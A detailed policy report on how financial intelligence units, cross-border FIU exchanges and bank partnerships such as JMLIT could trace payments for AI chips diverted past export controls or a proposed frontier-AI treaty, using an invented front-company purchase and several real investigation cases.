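# Cross-border financial intelligence sharing and the tracing of payments for diverted AI hardware

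## How suspicious payments become intelligence, and what a diverted chip purchase looks like to a bank

Financial intelligence is information about payments that a public authority has collected and analysed because it suspects a crime behind them. Almost every country has a financial intelligence unit (FIU) for this work. Banks and some other businesses report suspicious payments to the FIU, which analyses the reports and passes its results to police, prosecutors and other authorities. FIUs also exchange information with each other, since a payment that looks odd in one country often began in another. Governments built the system to fight money laundering, at first mainly of drug money, and later extended it to terrorist financing. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022, and some lawyers and researchers now think the same system could help catch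 people who buy these chips for users barred from having them.

### From a bank's suspicion to a police file

A bank's monitoring software compares each customer's payments with what the bank knows about that customer. It raises an alert when, for instance, a small import business suddenly receives fifty times its usual turnover. An employee reviews the alert and may find a harmless explanation. If the payments still look suspicious, the bank must file a suspicious transaction report (STR) with the financial intelligence unit (FIU) of the country in which it operates. American and British banks call this a suspicious activity report (SAR), and Australian banks call it a suspicious matter report (SMR). The bank doesn't need proof to file a report, and it must not tell the customer about it.

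What an employee finds suspicious depends a good deal on what others have told the bank to look for. FIUs and international bodies study past cases and publish typologies, which describe how people finance a particular kind of crime and give warning signs that a bank can build into its software or staff training.

FIU analysts compare the report with earlier reports, company registers, police files and customs declarations, and can ask the bank follow-up questions. The Egmont Group's *Principles for Information Exchange Between Financial Intelligence Units* (2025), the rulebook of the worldwide association of FIUs, defines a bank's raw data as "information" that becomes "financial intelligence" only through this analysis. The FIU then sends its findings to the police or another authority, which decides whether to open a case. The findings normally serve as a lead, and detectives who want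 the bank records for a trial usually have to obtain them again by court order.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets and assesses anti-money-laundering standards, expects every country to run such a system. Its Recommendation 29 calls for an FIU that receives and analyses STRs, can demand more information from the firms that file them, and has access to financial, administrative and police records. Recommendation 40 calls on FIUs and other authorities to help their foreign counterparts quickly, whether or not they are asked.

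These duties cover money laundering, the financing of terrorism and what FATF calls predicate offences. A predicate offence is the underlying crime whose proceeds somebody launders, such as fraud or drug trafficking, and national law decides which crimes qualify. The concept fits chip smuggling awkwardly because a launderer starts with dirty money, whereas someone who buys servers for a barred user may start with legal money and commit the crime by diverting the servers. The smuggler's fee or margin can still count as criminal proceeds, but only if the FIU's own country treats a breach of export controls as a predicate offence.

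### How the information crosses a border

FIUs, prosecutors and banks each have their own way of getting information from abroad.

An FIU can directly ask a foreign FIU what it holds on a company or an account, and the foreign FIU can query banks in its own country on the requester's behalf. FIUs can also share information without being asked, which they call a spontaneous disclosure. Much of this traffic runs over an encrypted network, the Egmont Secure Web, under rules that let the sender limit how the recipient uses the material. The recipient can use it as intelligence to decide where to look next.

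Prosecutors who need evidence from another country request it through mutual legal assistance. The request goes through a designated office in each country, under a treaty or a promise of reciprocity, and a court or other authority in the receiving country then orders the bank to hand over its records. This is slower than sharing financial intelligence, but prosecutors can use the records at trial.

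Banks can also share information without going through a government. A banking group with branches in several countries can compare what the branches know about a client, as far as secrecy and data-protection laws allow. A bank that passes on a payment for another bank can ask it who the customer is and what the money is for. Some countries have also set up standing public-private partnerships, such as Britain's JMLIT and Australia's Fintel Alliance, in which authorities and banks share more than the legally required reports.

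### An invented purchase

Compute diversion means getting AI chips or servers, or access to them, to a user the rules bar from having them. Compute-diversion finance is the money that pays for it. The following purchase is invented, but each part of it is ordinary.

A buyer in country A wants $200 million worth of AI servers that it is not allowed to have. It sends the money to a front company in country B that exists only to hide the buyer. The front company orders the servers from a reseller in country C, which buys them from the manufacturer's distributor in country D. The servers then travel to the buyer by a separate route. If we ignore margins, $200 million crosses a border three times.

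*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary, puts the price of sixteen Nvidia H100 chips at about $500,000 in 2025. At that price the order comes to about 6,400 H100s, the chip researchers commonly use as a unit of computing capacity.

| Bank | What the bank sees | What it does not see |
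|---|---|---|
| Buyer's bank in A | A known client sends $200 million to a company in B, perhaps as a loan or an investment | That the money will buy servers |
| Front company's bank in B | A young company receives $200 million from A and soon sends it on to a reseller in C | Where the servers will end up |
| Reseller's bank in C | A computer reseller takes payment for a large order and pays its supplier | The buyer in A |
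| Distributor's bank in D | An established trade customer pays for stock | Everything before the reseller |

The bank in B has the best chance of noticing. One of the two warning signs for banks in the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, is a recently formed company that starts making large cross-border payments soon after a change in export rules. American prosecutors alleged in 2025 that one California exporter was founded 20 days after a licence requirement took effect. The front company in B would fit the guide's description unless the buyer had set it up years earlier or bought an old one.

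The firm's other sign is a payer who does not match the end user named in the shipping papers. In the invented purchase, no single party can make that comparison. The distributor has the statement naming who will use the servers, but its payment comes from the reseller, as it would in any honest sale. The reseller's bank knows the money came from B, but has probably never seen the end-user statement. A bank examines invoices and shipping documents when the parties use a letter of credit, which commits it to pay the seller if those documents are in order. With a plain transfer, it has names, an amount and a line of reference text.

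The US government's advice has the same gap. *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), from BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that administers US export controls, warns of customers with almost no online presence, freight forwarders named as final recipients, and data centres that cannot confirm they have the power and cooling to run the equipment. These are useful warning signs for an exporter, who can ask for a site visit, but a bank rarely has any of this information.

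If the parties pay in dollars, the money probably passes through large New York banks that hold accounts for foreign banks. One of these banks could handle all three transfers, and so might come closer to seeing the whole purchase. But it would have three separate messages, possibly weeks apart, about companies that are not its customers, and nothing in them would mark the transfers as one purchase.

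So an FIU has to put the pieces together. Suppose the bank in B files an STR. The FIU in B can see money arriving from A and leaving for C. It must ask A's FIU who the buyer is and C's FIU what the reseller did with the money. C's FIU must in turn ask D's for the distributor's papers. The buyer can easily lengthen this work by adding another front company or splitting the order among several resellers.

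### Today's export controls and a limit that does not exist yet

Two different kinds of rule could make this purchase illegal, and the evidence for them is of very different quality.

American export rules make it an offence to send certain chips to certain places or users without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also requires a licence in some cases where the supplier knows that a cloud provider will use the chips to train models for a Chinese company with military-intelligence or weapons uses in mind. Prosecutors have described in court papers how money moved when people broke these rules. In January 2026, according to Morrison Foerster, BIS changed the rules for some older chips bound for China, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Whether a $200 million order is a crime may therefore depend on the chip model and a licence number, and a payment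 message need not contain either.

An international limit on developing frontier AI, the most capable systems, has so far only been proposed. The draft by Scher and colleagues would prohibit training any model with more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic unit of computation) and would forbid anyone to keep chips equivalent to more than sixteen H100s outside monitored facilities. A forbidden purchase could then be as small as about $500,000, an amount that businesses routinely pay without drawing attention. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, expects the violators to be covert state projects, established AI companies, and rogue academics or other researchers with few resources. Wealthy individuals and criminal groups could also afford the chips, so they belong on the list too. Financial intelligence is most useful against private violators,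 because a state can route money through banks it controls and tell its own FIU to keep quiet.

The two cases also differ in what the buyer's government wants. When a company in A evades American export controls, A's government may be glad to have the servers. If A had signed a treaty setting a global limit, the same company would be breaking A's own law, and A's FIU would have a reason to answer questions about it. Nobody has signed such a treaty, so this cooperation is only a hope. Evidence from today's smuggling can show what banks and FIUs notice, but it may understate how much help they would get under a treaty.

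### Financial intelligence in proposals to verify AI agreements

Researchers who design such limits have given payments rather little attention. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) sorted the measures in eight proposals for enforcing or verifying an AI agreement and found that only two proposals included financial intelligence.

The earlier is *Verification methods for international AI agreements* by Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), which includes it among ten methods. They suggest that governments require banks to flag large or unusual purchases of specialised AI hardware, watch payments to known chip makers and compare the results with customs data. Their precedent is an American case from the early 2010s, in which one bank's SAR led to the discovery of an international bribery scheme and the seizure of more than $100 million. The case is encouraging but easier than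 a diverted chip purchase, because bribes are criminal money from the start.

Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that financial monitoring has limits. Many AI-related purchases have legitimate uses, which makes the forbidden ones hard to pick out, and the monitoring may be out of proportion to what it finds. Bank secrecy laws and weak international cooperation hinder it, and shell companies offer an obvious way to evade it. They still class it among the methods a state can use with little or no access granted by the state it suspects. That is true of at most part of the invented purchase, because the authorities in D can examine the distributor's account on their own but need C to tell them who paid the reseller.

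The other proposal is by Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They reason that covert AI projects are expensive and might leave a "substantial money trail" in purchases of chips, raw materials and data-centre parts. They rate the method's feasibility as high and estimate that governments could set it up in under a year. These ratings assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of their ratings. They give no figure for how often the method would catch anyone.

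More recent work gives the method a narrower role. Scher would use it on organisations and people already under watch, to detect chip rentals or hiring. He also reports an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two well-known models needed less computing capacity than eight H100s, or roughly $250,000 of hardware at the price above. He knows of no method that would reliably find every cluster of that size. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that smuggled chips may lack the formal records on which financial intelligence and supply-chain tracking depend. The draft treaty of Scher and colleagues lists eleven ways of locating chips, from satellite images to sting operations, but does not include payment tracing. A forum post, *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, borrows only the idea from anti-money-laundering practice and proposes a system that tracks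 key points in AI infrastructure for signs of a large training run.

In one size range, payments could matter more than these proposals allow. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, and that detection falls off sharply below that. The invented order, at 6,400 H100s, would draw a little over 6 megawatts. That is small enough for satellites to miss, but a bank in a small country might still ask about the $200 million.

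### Three deadlines

The best time to stop a purchase by tracing its payment is before the supplier is paid, which in the example means before the reseller's money reaches the distributor in D. Until then, a bank can hold the transfer, an FIU with the necessary powers can suspend it, or the distributor can decline the order, all without anyone having to find a server.

Once the distributor has been paid, the next deadline is the arrival of the hardware. Until then, the distributor may still be able to hold the shipment, and customs officers can seize it at any border on the way if someone tells them which crates to open. This deadline matters most for export controls, because their purpose is to keep the hardware from reaching certain users.

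After delivery, authorities have until the training run ends to find the building, probably in A, and enter it or cut off its power. How long they have depends on where a future agreement sets its limit. By the draft treaty's arithmetic, 1,000 H100s perform 10^24 operations in 11.7 days, so the 6,400 in the example would need less than two days. Other proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison set the limit at 10^25, which the same machines would reach in about 18 days, or at 10^27, which would take them about five years. Installing the servers adds some time in every case. Under the strictest limit, authorities would need to act before the hardware arrives or very soon afterward.

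The end of the training run matters because the finished model is a file that people can copy. Barnett points out that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a cluster of a few chips can run it, and that it may be impossible to prove to other governments that nobody kept a copy. Seizing the servers would still prevent the next run, but for the model that already exists, tracing the money can only help punish those responsible and deter others.

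### Four views

People who accept this account still disagree about how useful the system is. Some think the existing network of FIUs is enough, since it already reaches nearly every country and only needs to take on compute diversion. Others would focus on the banks, because a briefed bank in B is more likely to notice the front company than an FIU waiting for reports. A third group wants to link national systems so that the three payments appear together without a chain of requests. Sceptics think the whole system produces too little for its cost and would do no better with chips. These views differ on whether the channels detect illegal chip purchases at all, whether A, B, C and D would answer each other's questions, and how long a trace takes compared with the three deadlines.

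## The case that the existing network of financial intelligence units is enough

The FIU in B can already write to the FIUs in A and C over an encrypted network, under rules that nearly every country's FIU has accepted. A system built specially for AI hardware would probably take years to negotiate and start with fewer members. The people who run the network make this case about money laundering, fraud and terrorism, so applying it to chips is an inference.

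Elżbieta Franków-Jaśkiewicz, who chairs the Egmont Group, spoke at the first conference of AMLA, the European Union's new anti-money-laundering authority, about what an FIU gains by requesting information from abroad. According to the Egmont Group's *International cooperation is central to effective financial intelligence*, an FIU can check an analyst's hypothesis against foreign records, find people and assets it would otherwise miss, and get the information while police can still act on it. The same account recommends using FIU exchanges for speed and formal legal assistance for evidence. In the Egmont Group's *Annual Report 2024–2025*, Elisa de Anda Madrazo, then President of FATF, credits FIUs with "putting the FATF standards into practice". Yan Liu, General Counsel of the International Monetary Fund, calls them "a trusted bridge between reporting institutions and law enforcement" and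 says they help to fight weapons proliferation, among other things. Export controls on chips are fairly closely related to the controls on weapons technology.

### From 13 units to 186

Representatives of the first FIUs met at the Egmont Palace in Brussels on 9 June 1995 and set up an informal forum, which they named after the palace. The Egmont Group began with 13 members and had 151 about a decade ago and 182 in July 2025. A year later, at its annual meeting in Baku, it admitted the units of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eswatini, Madagascar and Rwanda, which brought membership to 186, according to the group's *2026 Egmont Plenary, Baku, Azerbaijan Co-Chairs’ Statement* (2026). The group has a small secretariat in Canada and leaves investigations to each country's own authorities.

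Taiwan's participation in the Egmont Group matters a good deal for hardware because TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips there. Taiwan has no seat at the United Nations or INTERPOL, but its FIU joined the group in 1998 and takes part under the name "AMLD, Taiwan". An investigator in another member country can therefore ask about a Taiwanese supplier's customer through the same channel used for any other member.

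The Egmont Group launched the Egmont Secure Web in 1997 and replaced it in 2023 with a system that the group manages itself. FIUs can use the new system to write to each other but not to search each other's records, although the group is developing a way to match data between members. FIUs may also use other networks that are at least as secure, such as FIU.NET, which links units in the European Union.

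Some national laws require two FIUs to sign a memorandum of understanding before they exchange information, even if both belong to the network. Members signed 47 of these memoranda at the 2025 meeting and 33 at the 2026 meeting, so some pairs of members still lacked one thirty years after the network began.

Under the Egmont Group's Charter, last revised in November 2025, members are bound by the Charter itself and the Principles for information exchange, while the Operational Guidance is only a recommendation (Egmont Group, 2025). A financial intelligence unit accepts these rules by joining a voluntary association, so they are binding only in a limited sense. If one unit complains about another, the group can review the case, draw up an improvement plan and, in the end, suspend or expel a member. In the 2024–2025 reporting year, it completed two reviews of formal complaints and found the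 units concerned non-compliant in both.

The revised Charter also contains 18 requirements meant to protect an FIU's independence from its own government. These partly address the concern that a government might tell its FIU to withhold information about a purchase the government approves of. However, existing members have until 30 November 2028 to comply and can ask for more time.

### One exchange, from the request to the police

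Suppose the bank in B has reported the front company. The company is three months old, has received $200 million from A, and has told the bank to pay a reseller in C. The FIU in B wants to know who the buyer in A is and what the reseller will do with the money.

Its analysts should do some work at home before they send a request abroad. *Effective informal operational and strategic information exchange* (2025), a guide for FIU staff from the Egmont Group, FATF, INTERPOL and the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime, advises against sending a request for every STR with a foreign element. The analysts should first have reason to think that the answer will help the case and that the other unit can provide it in time. In B, the work at home might mean finding out who registered the company, whether it has staff or a warehouse, and whether customs has any record of it importing computers.

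The FIU in B then writes to C over the Secure Web. Under the Principles, which the Egmont Group last amended in July 2025, it must describe the case, explain the link to C, give the reason for the request and, as far as possible, say how it will use the answer. In practice it would name the reseller, give the account number and the amount, and explain why it suspects a crime. It should also name the predicate offence if it knows it. Naming the offence may be the hardest part of a request about a chip purchase, because the payment alone does not show that anyone broke an export rule.

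The request also has to be narrow. B can ask C about one reseller's dealings with one front company, but not for a list of everyone who bought servers last year. If it wants records going back many years, it has to justify the period. The joint guide tells units to avoid "fishing expeditions". This protects small FIUs, some of which have few analysts to spare for other countries' questions.

Paragraph 25 of the Principles applies the same idea to requests sent to several FIUs at once. B may write to A and C on the same day, since the payment connects them both to the case. It should not send the front company's name to all 186 members in the hope that somebody recognises it, because it could not justify the link to most of them. This limits the search for diverted servers, since an investigator who knows that a shipment has left C but not where it went needs a reason to ask each FIU on the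 possible routes.

If the bank in B is still holding the payment, the FIU in B will want an answer within days. It can mark the request urgent if it gives adequate reasons and deals at the outset with consent to pass the information on. It should not do so if the police have already asked for the same information through their own channels. The FIU in C must then make its best efforts to reply by the date B has given. If it doubts the urgency, the two units are supposed to discuss the question and settle it.

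**The acknowledgement and the first reply.** C should confirm that it has received the request and answer "in a timely manner". The Principles' glossary defines a timely exchange circularly, as one carried out as swiftly as possible and as the Principles prescribe. The only specific period is in paragraph 28, which encourages units to send at least an interim reply within 30 business days. That reply may be partial, or may only report that the search has found nothing so far. The Principles set no deadline for a full answer, even after an interim reply.

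C's analysts first check their own database for earlier STRs about the reseller, then any police, tax or company records. They should also be able to request information from banks in their country on B's behalf. Under paragraph 18, they should share whatever they could obtain if the case were their own, subject to restrictions that either unit imposes. The reseller's bank could supply account statements, the names of the people who control the account, and perhaps the invoice. The statements would show the payment to the distributor in D, which B's FIU had no other way to see. Bank secrecy is not an acceptable reason for C to refuse, though material that a lawyer holds under professional privilege is exempt.

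C replies with what it has found and specifies what B may do with it. B's analysts can use it freely to understand the case. Under the Charter, units exchange information freely for analysis, need the sender's consent for any other use, and must protect confidentiality.

Most of the reply's value depends on C's consent to pass it on, because an FIU usually cannot seize a crate or arrest a director and has to tell police, customs or the export-control agency. Since May 2022, the Principles have left less room for delay in getting that consent. Under paragraph 32, the FIU in B may assume that C consents to its passing the information to the authorities it named in the request, unless C explicitly refuses and explains why. A careful analyst will therefore name customs and the export-control agency in the first message. If B later wants to give the material to an authority it did not name, it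 has to ask C again.

C can still refuse consent on several grounds. One that could matter for chips is that the use falls outside C's laws on money laundering and terrorist financing. B's prosecutors would still need mutual legal assistance for a trial, but they would at least know which account to ask about.

B should afterwards tell C how it used the information and what resulted. This is partly a courtesy, but it also gives C's analysts a reason to take the next request seriously. Cooperation depends on reciprocity, so a unit may decline to help one that repeatedly gives little back.

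The FIU in B could instead make a spontaneous disclosure, which needs no reply, to A, C or both. If it arrives before the money, it might prompt C's FIU to look at the reseller on its own initiative. But B's FIU may never hear what happened, because the receiving unit is asked to report back only if the disclosure leads to a successful investigation or prosecution.

### Stopping the payment

Information helps meet the earliest of the three deadlines only if someone can hold the money. Under a paragraph added by the 2025 amendments, FIUs should be able to exchange information quickly enough to suspend a transaction, and should check that a foreign unit has the power to suspend transactions before asking it to do so.

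Many units have this power. Of the 139 members that answered the group's 2025 survey, 97 can postpone or suspend transactions and 58 can freeze funds or other assets. Those 97 are a little over half of the group's 182 members at the time, but the true share could be much higher because 43 members did not answer.

The powers also differ in scope. Of the units surveyed, 83 reported that they could suspend transactions at every type of financial institution, while 19 reported a power over institutions that had already filed an STR. With the narrower power, the FIU in C might be unable to suspend transactions if the reseller's bank has never reported the reseller, which is likely when the reseller is an established business. B's own FIU is in a better position to act, because the bank there has filed a report and still has the money.

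### What the figures for 2024 show

The Egmont Group collects activity figures from its members every year. The main ones for 2024 were these.

| What members counted | Number in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Requests for information sent to other members | 22,625 |
| Spontaneous disclosures sent to foreign FIUs and other foreign authorities | 106,736 |
| STRs received from banks and other firms | 22,601,956 |
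| Reports received from other authorities in the unit's own country | 88,862 |
| Reports on transactions above a fixed amount | 852,208,870 |

These figures are good evidence for the view that the network works. The requests average about 124 a year per unit across the whole membership, or about 163 if divided among only the 139 units that answered the survey. Either way, the average unit sends two or three requests a week, so asking abroad is a routine part of the job. FIUs also volunteered information almost five times as often as they requested it. An analyst in B who wrote to C about a computer reseller would be using a channel that both offices know well.

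The annual totals are less useful for judging results. A request can concern one company or more than fifty, so the number of requests is a poor measure of the work involved. The totals also don't show how many requests got a useful answer, how many concerned trade in controlled goods, or how many led to a seizure. The figure for spontaneous disclosures includes those sent to foreign authorities other than FIUs, so it overstates the traffic between FIUs. Because not every unit takes part in the annual count, the totals omit an unknown amount of activity, and part of any change from one year to the next may come from a change in which units answered.

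That makes growth hard to judge. According to Money Laundering Bulletin's *Global exchange*, the group's then 164 members made 22,538 exchanges in 2017. If the two counts measure the same thing, requests barely grew in seven years while the group gained 18 members. But "exchanges" may include more than requests, and a shift towards spontaneous disclosures would also hold down the number of requests.

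FIUs sent about one request abroad for every thousand STRs they received. Supporters of the network can reply that the ratio is low because most suspicious payments are domestic, and that Franków-Jaśkiewicz and others now want better exchanges, not simply more of them. Another possible explanation is that analysts facing millions of reports never get to many of those with a foreign link. The totals fit both explanations. If the second is correct, a report about a front company in B might sit in a database until somebody has another reason to look for it.

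### A scam compound outside Manila

The Egmont Group gives an annual Best Egmont Case Award for investigations in which the exchange of financial intelligence made a difference. The Philippine FIU, the Anti-Money Laundering Council (AMLC), won the award presented in July 2025 with a case that shows fairly precisely what foreign units contributed.

On 13 March 2024, Philippine police raided a licensed offshore gaming company in a small town about an hour from Manila. They rescued 350 Filipinos and 280 foreigners. Trafficked workers told police they had posed on social media as people looking for romance, then persuaded their victims to invest in fake cryptocurrency schemes. The compound stood behind the town hall, and suspicion soon fell on the mayor.

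The AMLC then went through the bank reports on the mayor, the mayor's family and their businesses. Large cash and cheque transactions rose from about 3.5 million pesos in 2017 to 573 million, roughly $10 million, in 2020. Company papers for two gaming firms listed the same email addresses and contact people, who had links to the mayor. Details in one bank's STRs tied the mayor to the construction of the compound. The AMLC also briefed banks and other firms on the further reports it needed.

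The mayor and four other people, three of them foreigners, had founded the company that owned the compound. The AMLC sent requests about these four to several FIUs over the Secure Web, asking for their financial transactions, travel history and property. The chart accompanying the case names the Malaysian and Indonesian FIUs and Singapore's Suspicious Transaction Reporting Office. The AMLC learned from one foreign unit that two of the suspects had been arrested with others in a large money-laundering case in 2023 and later convicted. The chart identifies this as Singapore's S$3 billion case. Another suspect was reportedly a fugitive wanted at home for running illegal gambling. A European FIU reported that one suspect had acquired assets worth about €2.6 million in its country, identified in the chart as Cyprus, and the AMLC asked for their seizure through mutual legal assistance.

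In July 2024, four months after the raid, the AMLC obtained an order freezing bank accounts, property and vehicles. In September, prosecutors found grounds to charge the mayor and others with human trafficking, and in January 2025 the Department of Justice approved 62 counts of money laundering against the mayor and 31 others. The state wants to confiscate assets worth about 5 billion pesos ($86.9 million).

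The case is good evidence that FIUs answer each other's requests. With help from foreign FIUs, the AMLC learned within months who its suspects were, which it could hardly have done from Philippine records. The case is weaker evidence that FIUs help to trace money, because most of the assets were in the Philippines and easy to see. The compound, where police were present on the first day, accounts for $67.8 million of the $86.9 million total. Other real estate, cash, cars and a helicopter make up the rest, so the total does not include the property in Cyprus.

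The lead did not come from the financial system either. The payments grew more than a hundredfold between 2017 and 2020, but the published account starts with a police raid in 2024. In an equivalent case of diverted chips, investigators would find the servers first and the payments afterwards.

The runner-up, an Indian case, is closer to the kind of evidence this view needs. According to the same Egmont Group report, the case started from STRs. India's FIU used software to group related reports and follow money between accounts, and identified an unauthorised foreign-exchange broker that collected investors' money through shell companies posing as online shops. Former bankers had trained the shells' nominal directors to answer questions from banks. The network sent money abroad against fake invoices for imported services, which is similar to what a front company does when it buys servers.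 Seven foreign FIUs replied to India's requests, and the authorities seized or froze assets worth about $194 million, roughly a quarter of them abroad. By then the broker had run its Indian business for about five years and taken an estimated $6 billion, so the seized and frozen assets amounted to around 3 per cent of what it had taken.

Taiwan won the Egmont Group's award for best case in July 2026, with 76 of the 106 valid votes. Its FIU had helped Taipei prosecutors pursue the Prince Group, which the Taiwanese authorities link to fraud compounds. Investigators combined information from formal and informal international cooperation. *調查局出席艾格蒙聯盟亞塞拜然年會 查「太子集團」獲選最佳案例* (劉, 2026), a report for the Taiwanese news site ETtoday, puts the seizures at $175 million, including 11 luxury homes, 35 cars and the contents of 337 accounts. For tracing payments for diverted AI hardware, the case is useful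 evidence that an FIU in the country most important to chip supply can run a large case with foreign help.

However, these cases all won prizes, and units choose which cases to enter. They show what the network can do when several offices are interested and everyone considers the crime serious, but not how it handles an ordinary request.

### A handbook for faster help

Four organisations published the guide for FIU staff in 2025 as a companion to a longer handbook on international cooperation in money-laundering cases, along with similar guides for police and prosecutors. It is meant to address the practical obstacles to informal cooperation, in which officials help each other directly without a formal treaty request. The annual report describes complex money-laundering investigations and prosecutions as "one of the least effective areas" of the whole system. This is a considerable admission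 from the network's own management, although it concerns what happens after intelligence arrives as much as the exchange itself.

The Egmont Group, FATF, INTERPOL and UNODC recommend that each FIU appoint specific staff to handle foreign requests, use standard templates, keep a contact available around the clock for urgent cases, and agree in advance to let the recipient pass information on. They suggest that, before a case comes up, units sign memorandums with countries whose law requires them and get to know the FIUs with which they share the most risk. They also encourage "diagonal cooperation" between an FIU and other kinds of agencies, foreign or domestic, such as customs.

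The last suggestion suits compute diversion well, since the people who know most about a shipment are usually outside the FIU. Under the Principles, an export-control agency in D can already ask its own FIU to put a question to the FIU in C, as long as the request makes clear who wants the information and why. The agency in D would not need a new agreement with the banks in C.

The handbook and guides are only advisory, so they do not oblige slow units to work faster, and an FIU with five analysts cannot staff a desk at night even if they recommend it. They do suggest that the main obstacles are staffing, law and habit, which members can improve without redesigning the network. The case that the existing network is enough depends heavily on that diagnosis.

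### What would be needed for chips

On this argument, the invented purchase requires no change to the rules. The FIU in B lacks a lead worth sending: a named company, an account, and a reason to think the sale is a crime.

The reason is partly legal. The Principles oblige FIUs to cooperate on predicate offences, but they mention the financing of weapons proliferation only in a paragraph encouraging FIUs to support aligning their national laws with the Principles. If both B and C treat a breach of export controls as a predicate offence, the existing text covers the request. If C does not, its FIU may still choose to help, but B has a weaker claim to that help. A future treaty limiting frontier AI could require its signatories to make violations a predicate offence. The Egmont rules would then apply without amendment, which would be a simple way to let signatories share financial intelligence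 about violations.

The lead need not come from a bank. FIUs received 88,862 reports from other authorities in their own countries in 2024, and the Philippine case shows how much an FIU can do once police have given it names. For chips, the trace could start with the seller. Suppose the distributor in D becomes suspicious because the reseller cannot say which data centre will house the servers, and tells the export-control agency. The agency informs D's FIU, which asks C's FIU who paid the reseller. C's FIU names the front company, and B's FIU can then identify the buyer in A. The same four FIUs exchange the same facts, but the trace begins with someone who has seen the order and knows that the goods are controlled.

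The group could also help banks and analysts to recognise such purchases, as it has done for environmental crime. It first surveyed members on their experience and collected cases. A second project then produced bulletins with warning signs for particular offences, including illegal logging, fishing and mining. The heads of FIUs endorsed the bulletins in July 2026. A few interested members could propose the same for AI hardware. However, the group's working group on information exchange acknowledges that many FIUs make little use of some of its publications.

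This view is most convincing once somebody has a suspect. In the Philippine investigation, 630 rescued people showed why the case mattered, and banks' reports in the Indian one mentioned complaints of cybercrime. A diverted server order leaves no victim to complain. The distributor and the reseller have both been paid, and the front company's bank has seen a large payment that might be legal. Unless an exporter or a customs officer raises the alarm, the first report has to come from a bank employee who knows what a suspicious purchase of AI hardware looks like.

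## The case for working directly with banks: the UK's JMLIT and Australia's Fintel Alliance

Bank employees are more likely to recognise a purchase of diverted AI hardware if someone has described one to them beforehand. Banks have the payment records, while police and other authorities know which companies and methods they suspect. When the two communicate mainly through suspicious transaction reports (STRs), banks have to guess what might interest the authorities, who have to wait for the reports. Supporters of public-private partnerships think banks find more suspicious activity, and find it sooner, if officials tell them what to look for.

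Officials can give a bank a name or a pattern, known as a typology. The bank can search its accounts for a name the same day, and may find directors, addresses and payments it had no reason to question before. It can use a typology to look for companies that nobody has named yet. The typology would matter more in the invented purchase, because the authorities in B have probably never heard of the front company. A bank employee who has read how such companies buy servers might ask who will use them before releasing $200 million. The bank could do this without help from A or C, and before the money reaches the reseller, well ahead of the earliest of the three deadlines.

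The officials who run the partnerships make this argument about fraud and money laundering. In *CEO speech AFIA Risk Summit*, Brendan Thomas, who heads AUSTRAC, Australia's FIU and anti-money-laundering regulator, told non-bank lenders that criminals use small payments that are almost invisible to any one business and become clear only in bulk. He also had some evidence that firms respond when an authority speaks to them directly. A year earlier, he had told the same audience that their reporting was too low. Since then, the sector's reports had risen from around 8,500 to almost 9,500 over comparable periods, and the number of firms filing them had grown by more than 20 per cent. But AUSTRAC had also criticised the lenders' controls, so fear of penalties may explain the rise as much as better information does.

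### The British taskforce and its legal gateway

The UK's Joint Money Laundering Intelligence Taskforce (JMLIT) began as a pilot in 2015. The National Crime Agency (NCA), which investigates serious and organised crime and houses the UK's FIU, developed it with the Home Office, the City of London Police, the trade body UK Finance and a few financial institutions. According to the NCA's *10 Year Anniversary of the UK's Public Private Partnerships* (2025), no equivalent country had anything like it. JMLIT has grown from 12 members to more than 200, including foreign banks, investment firms, payment processors, cryptocurrency businesses, and telecoms and technology companies. The National Economic Crime Centre (NECC), a multi-agency centre within the NCA, runs it.

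A British bank owes its customers confidentiality, so it can't normally hand over their records just because an investigator asks. Section 7 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013 lets anyone disclose information to the NCA if the disclosure helps the agency carry out one of its functions, and a bank that does so does not breach its duty of confidence. The NCA may also disclose what it knows to others, including banks, for purposes that the Act permits. Data-protection law still applies. Section 7 does not oblige banks to share information, so JMLIT depends on banks that want to help.

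For chips, this gateway has an advantage over the Egmont Group's rules, which oblige FIUs to cooperate on money laundering and its predicate offences. The NCA's functions cover serious and organised crime generally, so a bank could probably tell the agency about a front company buying servers before anyone had established whether the money was criminal. The NCA would still need a reason to treat the purchase as a serious crime, which would be harder to find if the purchase broke only American export rules.

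### How a case reaches the banks and comes back

A JMLIT case normally starts when an investigator brings names to the taskforce's operations group, where vetted bank staff hear about the case in confidence. The staff search their own banks' records for the names and for connected accounts, addresses and payments, and send back what they find through the section 7 gateway. Like a reply from a foreign FIU, this is intelligence and not yet evidence. A bank that becomes suspicious of a customer because of the search must still file a SAR.

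The main gain is that several banks look at the same question at once, whereas a SAR gives one bank's view of one customer. In 2023 the operations group supported an investigation, also involving the FBI and the US Secret Service, into the criminals behind Reveton, the first ransomware that its makers offered to other criminals as a service. Through the partnership, British investigators identified 11 new suspects and a bank account they hadn't known about. The work produced suspected real names for several people. Police in Spain arrested one of them, the Belarusian Maksim Silnikau, in 2023, and the United States later secured Silnikau's extradition. An investigator who knows the name of one front company would want similar help finding the buyer and any sister companies, which are a step or two removed from it.

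Expert groups do the slower work of writing typologies, with bank staff and officials using past cases to work out how money usually moves in one kind of crime. The NECC can then issue the typology as an alert. The NCA marks its alerts Red or Amber. A Red alert generally warns of a more immediate or specific threat, while an Amber alert adds more general information to what firms already know.

NECC (2026) counts 13 alerts in the financial year 2025/26, three of them Red. The Red alerts concerned a network that helps a "shadow fleet" evade sanctions, the evasion of trade sanctions on Russia, and the money launderers whom the NCA is pursuing in Operation Destabilise. Those launderers bought a bank in Kyrgyzstan partly to help evade sanctions, so all three alerts have some connection with sanctions. This is encouraging for export controls, because in both fields a bank has to look for a forbidden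 recipient, and the money may be clean.

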